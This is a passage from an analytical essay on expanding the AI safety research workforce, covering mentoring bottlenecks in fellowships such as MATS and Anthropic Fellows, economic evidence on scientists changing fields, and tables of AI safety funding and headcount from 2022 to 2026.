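MATS sorts researchers into types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas by turning theoretical ideas into something testable, and Amplifiers manage people and projects so that a team can grow. Most organisations currently want Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations in Teichman's interviews expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI will do more of the everyday experimental work. Teichman suggests that training someone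 who can set an agenda may be worth more to the field than training another person to work on an existing one.

It is less clear that employers will advertise jobs for Connectors. Kidd said in the podcast that almost nobody hires them, since people good at this work usually lead an organisation already. When a reader of Teichman's findings asked, MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 interviews predicted later hiring, though Teichman thought the interviews had been "directionally correct".

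The interviewees also expect AI to raise the value of senior judgement. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code has a bad design and tell the tool how to fix it. Junior engineers more often accept the code as it is, and someone later has to rewrite it. Organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose research directions, check results and manage AI systems.

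AI agents could make it harder to produce new mentors. Juniors have traditionally justified their place on a team by doing routine work, and they develop research taste while doing it. If a mentor can give that work to an AI agent, a junior still takes up supervision time but contributes less. But juniors with AI tools can also run more experiments a month, so they get feedback more often and may learn faster. The interviews are also a year old, and coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the gap in code quality between juniors and seniors may have narrowed.

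The interviewees also described limits other than supervision. Some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Kidd adds that grantmakers have sometimes slowed the growth of young organisations because they consider fast growth risky.

### Fellowships have found many mentors

Training programmes have grown quickly despite the shortage of mentors. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, count more than 20 research fellowships and expect them to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is more than three times the roughly 600 people working in technical AI safety in 2025. Many of these fellows study policy or attend part-time, and some go through several programmes in a row. Even so, the field is probably training far more people than its employers can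 hire.

MATS is one of the most selective mentoring programs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026. Language models screened and scored the applications, which left 804 people for the mentors to assess. The mentors ranked 189 of them as possible picks, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. With twice as many places, MATS would probably run out of ranked applicants and have to lower its standards somewhat, although mentors may also stop ranking once they have enough names. Demand has grown faster than the number of places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts.

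The Anthropic Fellows programme, in which the company's employees supervise outside researchers, has grown even faster. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and fellowships now last four months. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), so the share may have fallen as the programme grew. Some recent fellows may not have finished their papers yet, but less supervision per fellow could also have contributed.

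SPAR said it expected over 200 mentees on more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, and it offered over 130 projects the following spring. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026 that runs until February 2027, with mentors from inside the company.

These programmes have had little trouble finding mentors. MATS grew from 20 to 100 mentors in two and a half years, or about 90% a year, far above the model's 24%. It also turned many applicants away. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 did mentor. Kidd says that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Advisers help MATS choose its mentors, so some rejections may reflect the advisers' research priorities more than the applicants' ability.

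Employers are short of mentors even though MATS rejects most people who volunteer to mentor, probably because the two jobs are quite different. MATS asks a mentor to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks. An employer needs someone who can guide a full-time researcher for years and answer for the results. Far fewer researchers can run a team than can spare an hour a week. Kidd told the podcast that once an organisation is growing quickly, it mainly considers whether a new person is worth the extra management and can soon manage others.

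Fellowships have therefore eased the first stage of training more than the later ones. A shortage remains at the step where trained juniors start working independently and then supervise others, which determines p and much of τ.

Evidence is mixed on whether growth has lowered the quality of fellows. One critic of Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputes this, saying that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently risen. But in an analysis by MATS (2026), average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. The mentors also changed between cohorts, so steady ratings do not prove that quality was steady. A former fellow who attended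 an early and a later cohort commented on Kidd's post that quality had probably fallen slightly, although the early cohort also had more very weak people.

Kidd thinks that as MATS has grown, the share of fellows who are strong Connectors has fallen, though the total number of strong Connectors has risen. If so, doubling the number of fellows would still produce more people who can set agendas, but fewer than twice as many.

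### Supervising more people with the same mentors

Group supervision is the most direct way to raise k. A mentor with four fellows spends four hours a week meeting each of them individually for an hour, but only one hour if they all meet together. Arthur Conmy, who mentors MATS fellows in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), holds a weekly group meeting and adds individual ones when someone needs help. Another MATS mentor offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting.

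Group meetings may teach research taste better than they seem to. A fellow who hears a mentor critique three other projects as well as her own sees four times as many decisions as she would in individual meetings. But she gets less help with her own problems, and a shy fellow with a failing project can go unnoticed. None of the programmes has published a comparison of group and individual meetings.

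Mentors can also share fellows. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort, Anthropic's mentors pooled their applications and pitched projects to the fellows, who had about a week to try some out before choosing. Each project had one primary mentor who made the main decisions, while others could join as co-mentors. A researcher with only an hour to spare can co-mentor without being responsible for a whole project. Pooling therefore makes better use of spare hours, but every project still needs a primary mentor who can lead it.

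Another way to spread the mentoring work is to let recent trainees teach beginners, as SPAR does. Mentoring seems to train the mentors too. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors reported that their own ability to mentor had improved by 18% on average, but nobody checked whether their later fellows did better. When recent trainees teach, beginners may learn research taste from people who have only just started to develop it.

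MATS also gives fellows a research manager, who checks on their progress and helps with stalled projects and grant applications. In the same survey, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done thanks to research managers. If mentors used this gain to supervise 10% more juniors, k would rise from 3 to 3.3 and tenfold growth would take 10 years instead of nearly 11. The gain is small, perhaps because research managers mostly take over coordination, which takes less of a mentor's effort than judging the research.

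### Mentors inside AI companies

Many of the most experienced safety researchers work at AI companies, so fellowships there give outside newcomers access to more mentors. Companies also offer resources that are hard to find elsewhere, such as the computing power worth about $15,000 a month that Anthropic gives each fellow. Teichman's interviewees said that newcomers cannot learn outside a company how to build safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions.

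The drawback for a funder is that Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and over a third of the fellows then join the company. This helps agendas that Anthropic already supports, but an agenda that no large company is pursuing gets few mentors this way and may lose some of its junior researchers to better-funded work. Kidd acknowledges that MATS's mentors have shifted from theory towards experiments. A theoretical agenda could therefore be short of mentors even while the total number of mentors grows quickly.

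### Longer fellowships and shorter trials

Teichman's interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for one. Anthropic, by contrast, has cut its fellowship from six months to four.

Longer training takes more mentor time per fellow. A mentor who keeps three fellows for a year, instead of taking three new ones every six months, trains three people a year instead of six. The longer format must then double the share of fellows who become mentors to produce as many new mentors. A selective extension takes less additional time, because mentors spend the extra months only on fellows who have already done well. But MATS accepts 80% of applicants to its extension, so it is not very selective among those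 who apply.

Some employers asked for the opposite, four-week trials whose only purpose is to find out who works well in their organisation. They thought this would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, at the price of little finished research. There is a good case for watching people work, because applications predict success poorly. In MATS's analysis, what applicants had submitted explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and scores on a standard coding test had almost no relation to them. (Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, which makes the application look less informative than it is. Applicants whom MATS rejected might have done much worse.)

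A trial helps to pick the right people but does not teach them much. If trials raised p from 0.3 to 0.45, growth in the model would rise to 33% a year and tenfold growth would take eight years. That would be useful, but it depends on four weeks being enough to recognise a future mentor, and the same employers doubt that three months is enough to recognise an independent researcher. An easier improvement is for mentors to write standard evaluations of their fellows, as Teichman's interviewees also suggested. Employers could then use what mentors had already observed over three months.

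### Managers and operations staff

Senior researchers spend part of their week on hiring, budgets and staff problems. Suppose one supervises for 10 hours a week and spends another 10 on these tasks. If a good manager takes over half of the tasks, the researcher can supervise 50% more people. In the model, k rises from 3 to 4.5, which has the same effect as the improvement in p above. People can also bring at least some management skill from other fields, unlike research taste.

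Kairos and Constellation argue that these people are now harder to find than researchers. They count about seven fellowships for non-research roles, with around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more in research. Many organisations in their networks get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. These figures come from the two organisations' own experience and what other organisations told them, and they published them while advertising a programme to fill this gap. Kidd similarly said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, and that good people managers with research experience are very hard to find.

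Part of the shortage may come from employers requiring knowledge of AI safety for jobs that don't need it. Kairos and Constellation think that experienced professionals from outside the field can do finance, legal and personnel work without knowing much about AI safety. They think that running a research programme or recruiting researchers does require that background, because someone without it would miss good opportunities. If employers require it too widely, they turn away people who could free up their senior researchers fairly soon. A senior researcher could also keep the decisions that need knowledge of the field and delegate the rest. Kidd describes a version of this at Google, where one person manages the research and another manages the people.

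Kairos and Constellation also expect motivated juniors to learn these roles fairly quickly. Through their Generator Residency, they planned to give 15 to 30 people three months of projects and mentoring in the summer of 2026. They hoped to place most job-seeking residents within a year of the programme's end, so the results will not be clear until the summer of 2027.

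## Moving established scientists into a new field

A field can avoid some of this slow training by hiring good researchers from other fields. A machine-learning professor who moves into AI safety has years of practice supervising students and choosing experiments, though she still has to learn which safety problems matter. Economists have studied how scientists respond to money mostly in US government research. Their results suggest that part of a budget increase goes toward higher pay, that most scientists will move only to topics close to their current one, and that their first work after a larger move tends to be less successful.

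### Larger budgets and higher pay

Most research spending is salaries, so if a funder doubles its budget while the number of qualified people stays the same, employers compete for them and much of the new money goes to higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of US households, and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), and mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. A general boom would probably have raised their pay too, so the difference suggests that the spending was responsible.

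Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that people credit with 150 extra years of research work really bought between 100 and 115. (Forbes ASAP wrote that "most of the money" went into salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary says only "a significant fraction".)

How much research a larger budget buys depends on the supply elasticity, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on salaries and everyone earns the same, multiplying the budget by m has these effects:

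pay is multiplied by m^(1/(1+ε))

the number of researchers is multiplied by m^(ε/(1+ε))

For a doubled budget this gives:

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 7% | 88% |

The AI safety field is tiny compared with the market for machine-learning researchers. Safety organisations could hire several hundred more of these researchers without changing their typical pay, so the bottom row is probably closest for that group. Experienced safety researchers are a much smaller group, and for them the top row is more realistic. If funders give five organisations money to hire the same 50 people, the money will mainly raise those people's pay.

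Higher pay eventually draws more people into science, but only if someone trains them. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that US policymakers had subsidized demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train more of them. A funder with a three-year deadline can't wait for new PhDs, so it has to find people who are already trained and willing to change fields.

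### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls for proposals, with money set aside for subjects it thinks need more work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. He scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare shared topics, and then looked at who applied.

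Similarity affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the most similar 1% of scientists had about 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

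One standard deviation is a fairly small move. In the paper's appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For her, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Scientists are reluctant to move partly for practical reasons, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Specialised knowledge and personal taste also keep them in their fields.

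Moving scientists into a fashionable field may cost somewhat less than this. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the calls may cover topics that scientists already found unattractive.

The fourfold figure also refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder may get some of the same effect by raising that chance. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants. If it had invited a smaller group of suitable scientists to apply and funded 30% of them, each one's expected funding would have been four times as high with grants of the same size. Scientists may not treat a better chance and a bigger grant as equivalent, but a 30% chance should attract some who would ignore an open call.

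Targeted calls can still be good value. In the published version, Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. The 2018 version had estimated that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same.

The strong effect of similarity is partly good news for AI safety, because the neighbouring field of machine learning is so large. If there were 100,000 machine-learning researchers in the world (a round number for illustration), the 1% whose work is closest to AI safety would be 1,000 people, more than the whole technical AI safety field had in 2025. A funder that could find those people could enlarge the field a lot without persuading anyone to make a big change.

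### How well the work goes after a move

Myers measured who applies for money, which is weak evidence of how good their work is after they move. Ryan Hill and colleagues studied this in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), using about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and a large set of US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited in the previous three years. The less the two overlapped, the larger the "pivot".

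Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

The penalty might instead arise because weaker researchers, or those who have run out of ideas, are more likely to change topic. To test this, Hill's team looked at scientists forced to change direction by an outside event, such as the retraction of research they had been building on. The penalty appeared for these scientists too. But an anonymous referee of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards or changing tastes among journals could explain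 part of the pattern. For example, if work on a new topic takes longer to attract citations, the penalty will look larger than it is.

Despite the penalty, hiring an established scientist from a distant field can make sense for a funder in a hurry. The alternative is often to train a beginner, who may need three years before she can work independently. A scientist who makes the largest kind of pivot can start this year, and is still about 30% as likely to write a highly cited paper as one who stays put (2.2% against 7.4%). The penalty may also be temporary, because Hill's measure compares each paper with the scientist's work from the previous three years and so mainly describes her first work in a new area. Citations are also a poor measure of how much a result improves AI safety. A moderately good paper on a neglected safety problem could easily be worth more than a highly cited one on a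 popular problem elsewhere.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a real increase of 66% to 76% depending on the price index. It then almost froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value by about 7% to 11%. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how these changes affected researchers.

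From 1997 to 2003, the number of new NIH awards rose by 30% and their average size by 59%. Much of the extra work went to postdocs, who are PhD holders in temporary jobs in a senior scientist's laboratory. Their number rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who lead the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the US, so American laboratories could grow faster than American universities could train people.

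When the growth stopped, the extra researchers had to compete for fewer grants. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for the main NIH grant to individual scientists:

| Year | Applications from first-time applicants | Their awards | Their success rate | Success rate of experienced applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6,817 | 1,545 | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 8,377 | 1,720 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
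| 2006 | 9,399 | 1,384 | 14.7% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH funded fewer first-time applicants than it had before its budget doubling began. Experienced applicants saw a similar proportional drop, but newcomers had less to fall back on. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20% to 30% of postdocs in the 2000s could expect a job in academic research, whereas about three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s got an academic job. Much of that decline came before the doubling, which did not reverse it.

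Scientists also responded to the lower success rates by writing more proposals. Successful applicants submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per new award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* describes the same pattern and adds that it left researchers with less time for research.

Careers can suffer after a surge even if nobody cuts the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen use a model in which the number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who enter. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 new people a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five equal annual steps, it must take in 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year. Openings fall by about two-thirds just because the field has reached its target, and people still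 in training at that point have the hardest time finding a job.

It is also hard to find clear evidence that the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count showing that biomedical publications from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, so the extra money may still have paid for better research.

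Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slow, steady growth because they assume that disruption grows faster than the number of people a field adds at once. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of people added that year, adding the same total in two years instead of four doubles the total disruption. This is a good argument for patience in medicine, which will still need researchers in 50 years, but a much weaker one for a funder who expects very capable AI in three years, because people who arrive in the fourth year would be too late.

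The funder could be wrong about the date, though. If AI progress is slower than expected and donations then level off, many current fellows could end up like the postdocs of 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that each research grant include some extra money for a reserve to support researchers when growth stops. AI safety funders could do the same fairly easily, and the reserve would also help protect researchers if a fall in AI share prices reduced donations.

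### The rush into COVID-19 research

The COVID-19 pandemic provides the strongest evidence that scientists can move into a new field quickly. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021) counted 720,801 people who had written about COVID-19 by August 2021, about a year and a half after the outbreak began. Half of them had published at least five full papers in their careers, and 23,520 ranked in the top 2% of their subfield by citations. The full group included people from all 174 subfields of science. Research on HIV, Ebola and Zika had never attracted people nearly as fast.

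Many of these people did not have to change their work much. An epidemiologist could apply an existing model to a new virus, and a hospital doctor could write about the patients on her ward. Journals also accepted papers faster. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, a review of 686 clinical articles, found a median of 13 days from submission to acceptance, compared with 110 days for earlier articles in the same journals.

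The same review gave the COVID-19 articles lower scores for their methods, whatever the type of study. *Following the science?* compared papers that four leading medical journals published in the first months of the pandemic. Its reviewers judged 33% of the COVID-19 papers to have a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the papers on other subjects. Inexperience with the topic may explain part of this gap, but so may the hurry, since by April 2020 even an expert on coronaviruses could not have followed COVID-19 patients for a year. Hill's team also found a pivot penalty among COVID-19 papers, so distance from a scientist's earlier work probably mattered too.

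The vaccines were a much greater success, and they depended on far fewer people. Companies developed and tested several vaccines, and regulators approved them, in less than a year. But researchers at Moderna, BioNTech and CureVac had already spent more than a decade working on mRNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions to the body's cells (*The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*). *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* also points to decades of work on stabilising mRNA and on the tiny fat particles that enclose it.

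Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared the publications, patents and clinical trials of BioNTech and Moderna with those of a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He attributed the difference largely to the years the two successful firms had spent on the technology and on trials for other diseases. Large drug companies then contributed factories and distribution networks.

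Public money removed much of the commercial risk. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, notes that American taxpayers spent billions of dollars to develop and produce Moderna's vaccine, and that NIH scientists made major contributions to it. Governments also ordered large numbers of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so the companies could build production lines early.

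The vaccine case therefore supports funding agendas before they look urgent. Most of the research and staffing steps in the lag were complete before the emergency began, and governments spent very large sums to shorten the funding and adoption steps. The case gives little support for waiting until an emergency and then expecting newcomers to start from nothing.

### Skills that carry over to AI safety

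Empirical AI safety resembles the easier cases. An engineer who trains language models to write code already knows the models, the software and much of the mathematics needed to test whether such models deceive their users. Her pivot would probably be small by Hill's measure. Some researchers outside dedicated safety organisations already write safety papers, so part of this movement happens without special grants.

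Equipment is also less of an obstacle than in biology, where a scientist who changes topic may have to leave her instruments behind. The computing power for one Anthropic fellow costs about $180,000 a year, more than many laboratory instruments, but a funder can rent it immediately and transfer it to another agenda if the first one fails.

Theoretical agendas need researchers from more distant fields, such as the mathematicians and economists the Alignment Project drew in. A funder can make the move easier by describing a safety problem in terms these researchers already use. Debate, for example, has a formal version in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. A complexity theorist can work on that version with the methods she already knows. However, she may prefer questions that lead to elegant proofs over those that matter most for real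 AI systems, so she still needs to work with someone who can tell which questions matter.

The vaccines were developed quickly partly because a trial gives a fairly clear answer within months, which exposes a newcomer's bad ideas. Alignment tests are much less conclusive, so if hundreds of researchers enter AI safety at once, experienced people will have to spend a lot of time separating the good work from the bad.

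Demand is also less certain. AI companies want some safety methods, especially those that make their products more reliable, but nobody has promised to adopt a method that slows a model down. A funder or government could copy the advance vaccine orders by promising to pay for any method that passes a stated test, but this would work only if people trusted the test.

### Competition with AI companies for staff

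Goolsbee described a government that bid up engineers' pay, so that private companies had to pay more for the same people. In AI, companies bid up the pay that charities and universities have to offer. Anthropic pays even its temporary fellows $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Permanent employees can also receive shares, which a charity cannot offer.

Hiring researchers at high salaries can also raise what an organization pays its existing staff. Suppose a charity employs 20 researchers at $200,000 each and hires five more from AI companies at $400,000 each. The new salaries cost $2 million a year. If the existing staff then negotiate raises to $300,000, the charity pays another $2 million a year, which brings the cost of each recruit to $800,000 a year. If the charity refuses the raises, some of its staff may leave for AI companies.

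Charities probably don't have to match company pay. Myers found that scientists care more about their topic than about the size of the grant, and someone already worried about AI risk may accept a large pay cut to work on it. But a funder who relies on such pay cuts will mostly recruit people who are already worried, and many of them may already work in AI safety.

An engineer at an AI company can move to its safety team at no cost to outside funders. She keeps her pay, her shares and her access to the best models. However, this does little for agendas that no company supports.

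Anthropic's stock market listing could make recruiting from the company easier. Once employees can sell most of their shares, some will be rich enough to hardly care what a charity pays. They include people with the experience that safety organisations lack most. How many leave will depend partly on the share price and on whether they think they can do more good elsewhere.

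## What AI safety funding since 2023 has produced

The largest private funders of AI safety have raised their yearly commitments about fivefold since 2024, a much faster rise than the doubling of the NIH budget. The number of safety papers has also grown very fast, while safety organisations have added people fairly slowly. It is hard to tell how many of the extra papers the money paid for, and even harder to tell whether they have made AI safer.

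### Funding from 2022 to 2026

Nobody keeps an official yearly total, so the table combines Coefficient Giving's figures for its own work on technical safety, security and field-building with estimates for other funders from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Amounts are in millions of dollars unless marked in pounds, and dashes mark years without a comparable figure. Most of the 2026 amounts are planned.

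| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| Eight smaller private funders | – | – | – | 61 | 334 |
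| Alignment Project (government-led) | – | – | – | £15m | £12m |
| Grant funds announced by AI companies | – | 20 | – | – | 5, plus computing power |

The series is weakest in its early years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has organised about $216 million in grants since 2019. Subtracting the four years in the table from that total leaves about $43 million for 2019 to 2022 combined. The FTX Future Fund also gave away Bankman-Fried's money in 2022, before collapsing with FTX that November.

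The top four funders in the table have figures for all of the last three years. Together they committed at most $245 million in 2024 and about $447 million in 2025, and they expect to commit about $1.27 billion in 2026. If every forecast in the table holds, private funders will commit about $1.85 billion in total in 2026.

The field will spend much less than that this year, because funders usually count a multi-year grant in full when they promise it. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research (more than $70 million over two years) and Epoch AI ($68 million over three) add about $138 million to its commitments but only about $58 million a year to the two organisations' budgets. Some of the promised money may also never be paid. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution is sure of only $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires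 and how much computing power it needs.

Several of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the *Bulletin*'s guess. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area, in which it includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The total could also fall again if AI companies lose much of their value. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely a drop of around 80% was within two years, and one respondent thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%.

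Public grant databases add up to a much lower total. Coefficient Giving's database listed $240.6 million from its main AI fund for 2026 by mid-October, although the organisation had committed $352 million in August alone. The database omits the Resolution grant and the new Redwood grant. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought Coefficient Giving's database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Manifund's broader database, Trace, covers about $3.5 billion in grants since 2007, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that the totals for funders who don't report their donations are guesses.

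Governments and companies have given much less in grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project is the main government-led fund. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. The companies' contributions include:

- $10 million from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in 2023;
- a pooled fund of more than $10 million, also set up in 2023, from which 11 projects received over $5 million in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and which now seems to be winding down;
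- $5 million from the data company Mercor in 2026;
- computing power that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years, for safety and security research in the UK;
- up to $50,000 per project in credits for training models, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes.

The table excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety staff and government spending on bodies such as UK AISI. The companies' staff spending alone could easily be many times what they give in grants, since the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on the everyday tuning of models.

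When funding grows, funders may make larger grants rather than try many more agendas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants worth $34 million in 2025 and 115 worth $63 million in its main round in 2026. The number of grants rose by 31% and the average grant by 41%, from about $390,000 to $549,000. During the NIH doubling, awards also grew more in size than in number. BlueDot, by contrast, has made almost 1,300 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, at an average of about $7,000, which can pay for a first experiment but hardly for a team.

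### What became of two open calls

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants through a programme called *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, so the budget could pay for five of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. To bring in newcomers quickly, the programme required no experience in alignment and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

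OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company never delivered that share. Quartz, summarising Kahn's report, added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One of Kahn's unnamed sources said the company had never settled whether the promise meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

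The grants may still have paid for good research, because the recipients worked outside OpenAI. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients or an account of the results, and the team most likely to use those results no longer existed five months after the grants launched. The adoption step can fail even when recognition and funding are fast.

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its technical AI safety call, which closed on 15 April 2025. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the announcement, described the call as "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding". Applicants began with just 300 words, and the money could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new organisation (Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*). Open Philanthropy reports that an earlier, smaller call gave $15.7 million to projects on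 deep learning, many of them in universities.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, increased its yearly commitments by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. If the call paid out exactly $40 million in 2025, it accounted for 22% of that rise. The organisation does not appear to have published the outcome of this experiment, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the grants went to new researchers or what those researchers found. Other funders could have used that information when planning their own calls.

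When funders do report results, these are often larger inputs, such as more people and money. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations, reports 30 organisations launched, 200 career changes and $500 million in further funding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites as a successful early grant the $143,000 that four Manifund grantmakers gave Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which announced its $160 million grant in July 2026. The growth is impressive, but it took almost three years, about as long as the deadline in the earlier example. Resolution also has other founders, so the grant is not entirely due to Timaeus's work, and most of the research it will fund has not yet been done.

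FAR.AI's expansion shows how long funders may have to wait for research results. It secured over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). It aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, up to three years after the money was promised. It will be hard to judge whether FAR.AI succeeded unless it defines "breakthrough" in advance.

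### The number of researchers

The headcount mentioned earlier, of about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, is the best available series on staff. Its compiler used an AI tool to help find safety organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. The 2025 list has 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year, below the 26% needed to double in three years. The compiler's previous model, from 2022, predicted only 484 people for 2025.

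Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew faster over the same three years, from about 100 FTEs to 500. Some of that growth may come from better counting. A researcher at one of the broader institutes on the list also objected that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant topics.

Readers' main objection to the technical count is that it covers people at organisations known for safety work rather than people who do safety research. It probably misses most Chinese research institutes, as well as academics such as a professor who studies how to stop models from deceiving users but calls herself a machine-learning researcher. It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but misses company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. It also overcounts, because not everyone at a safety organisation does research and Apart Research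 is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

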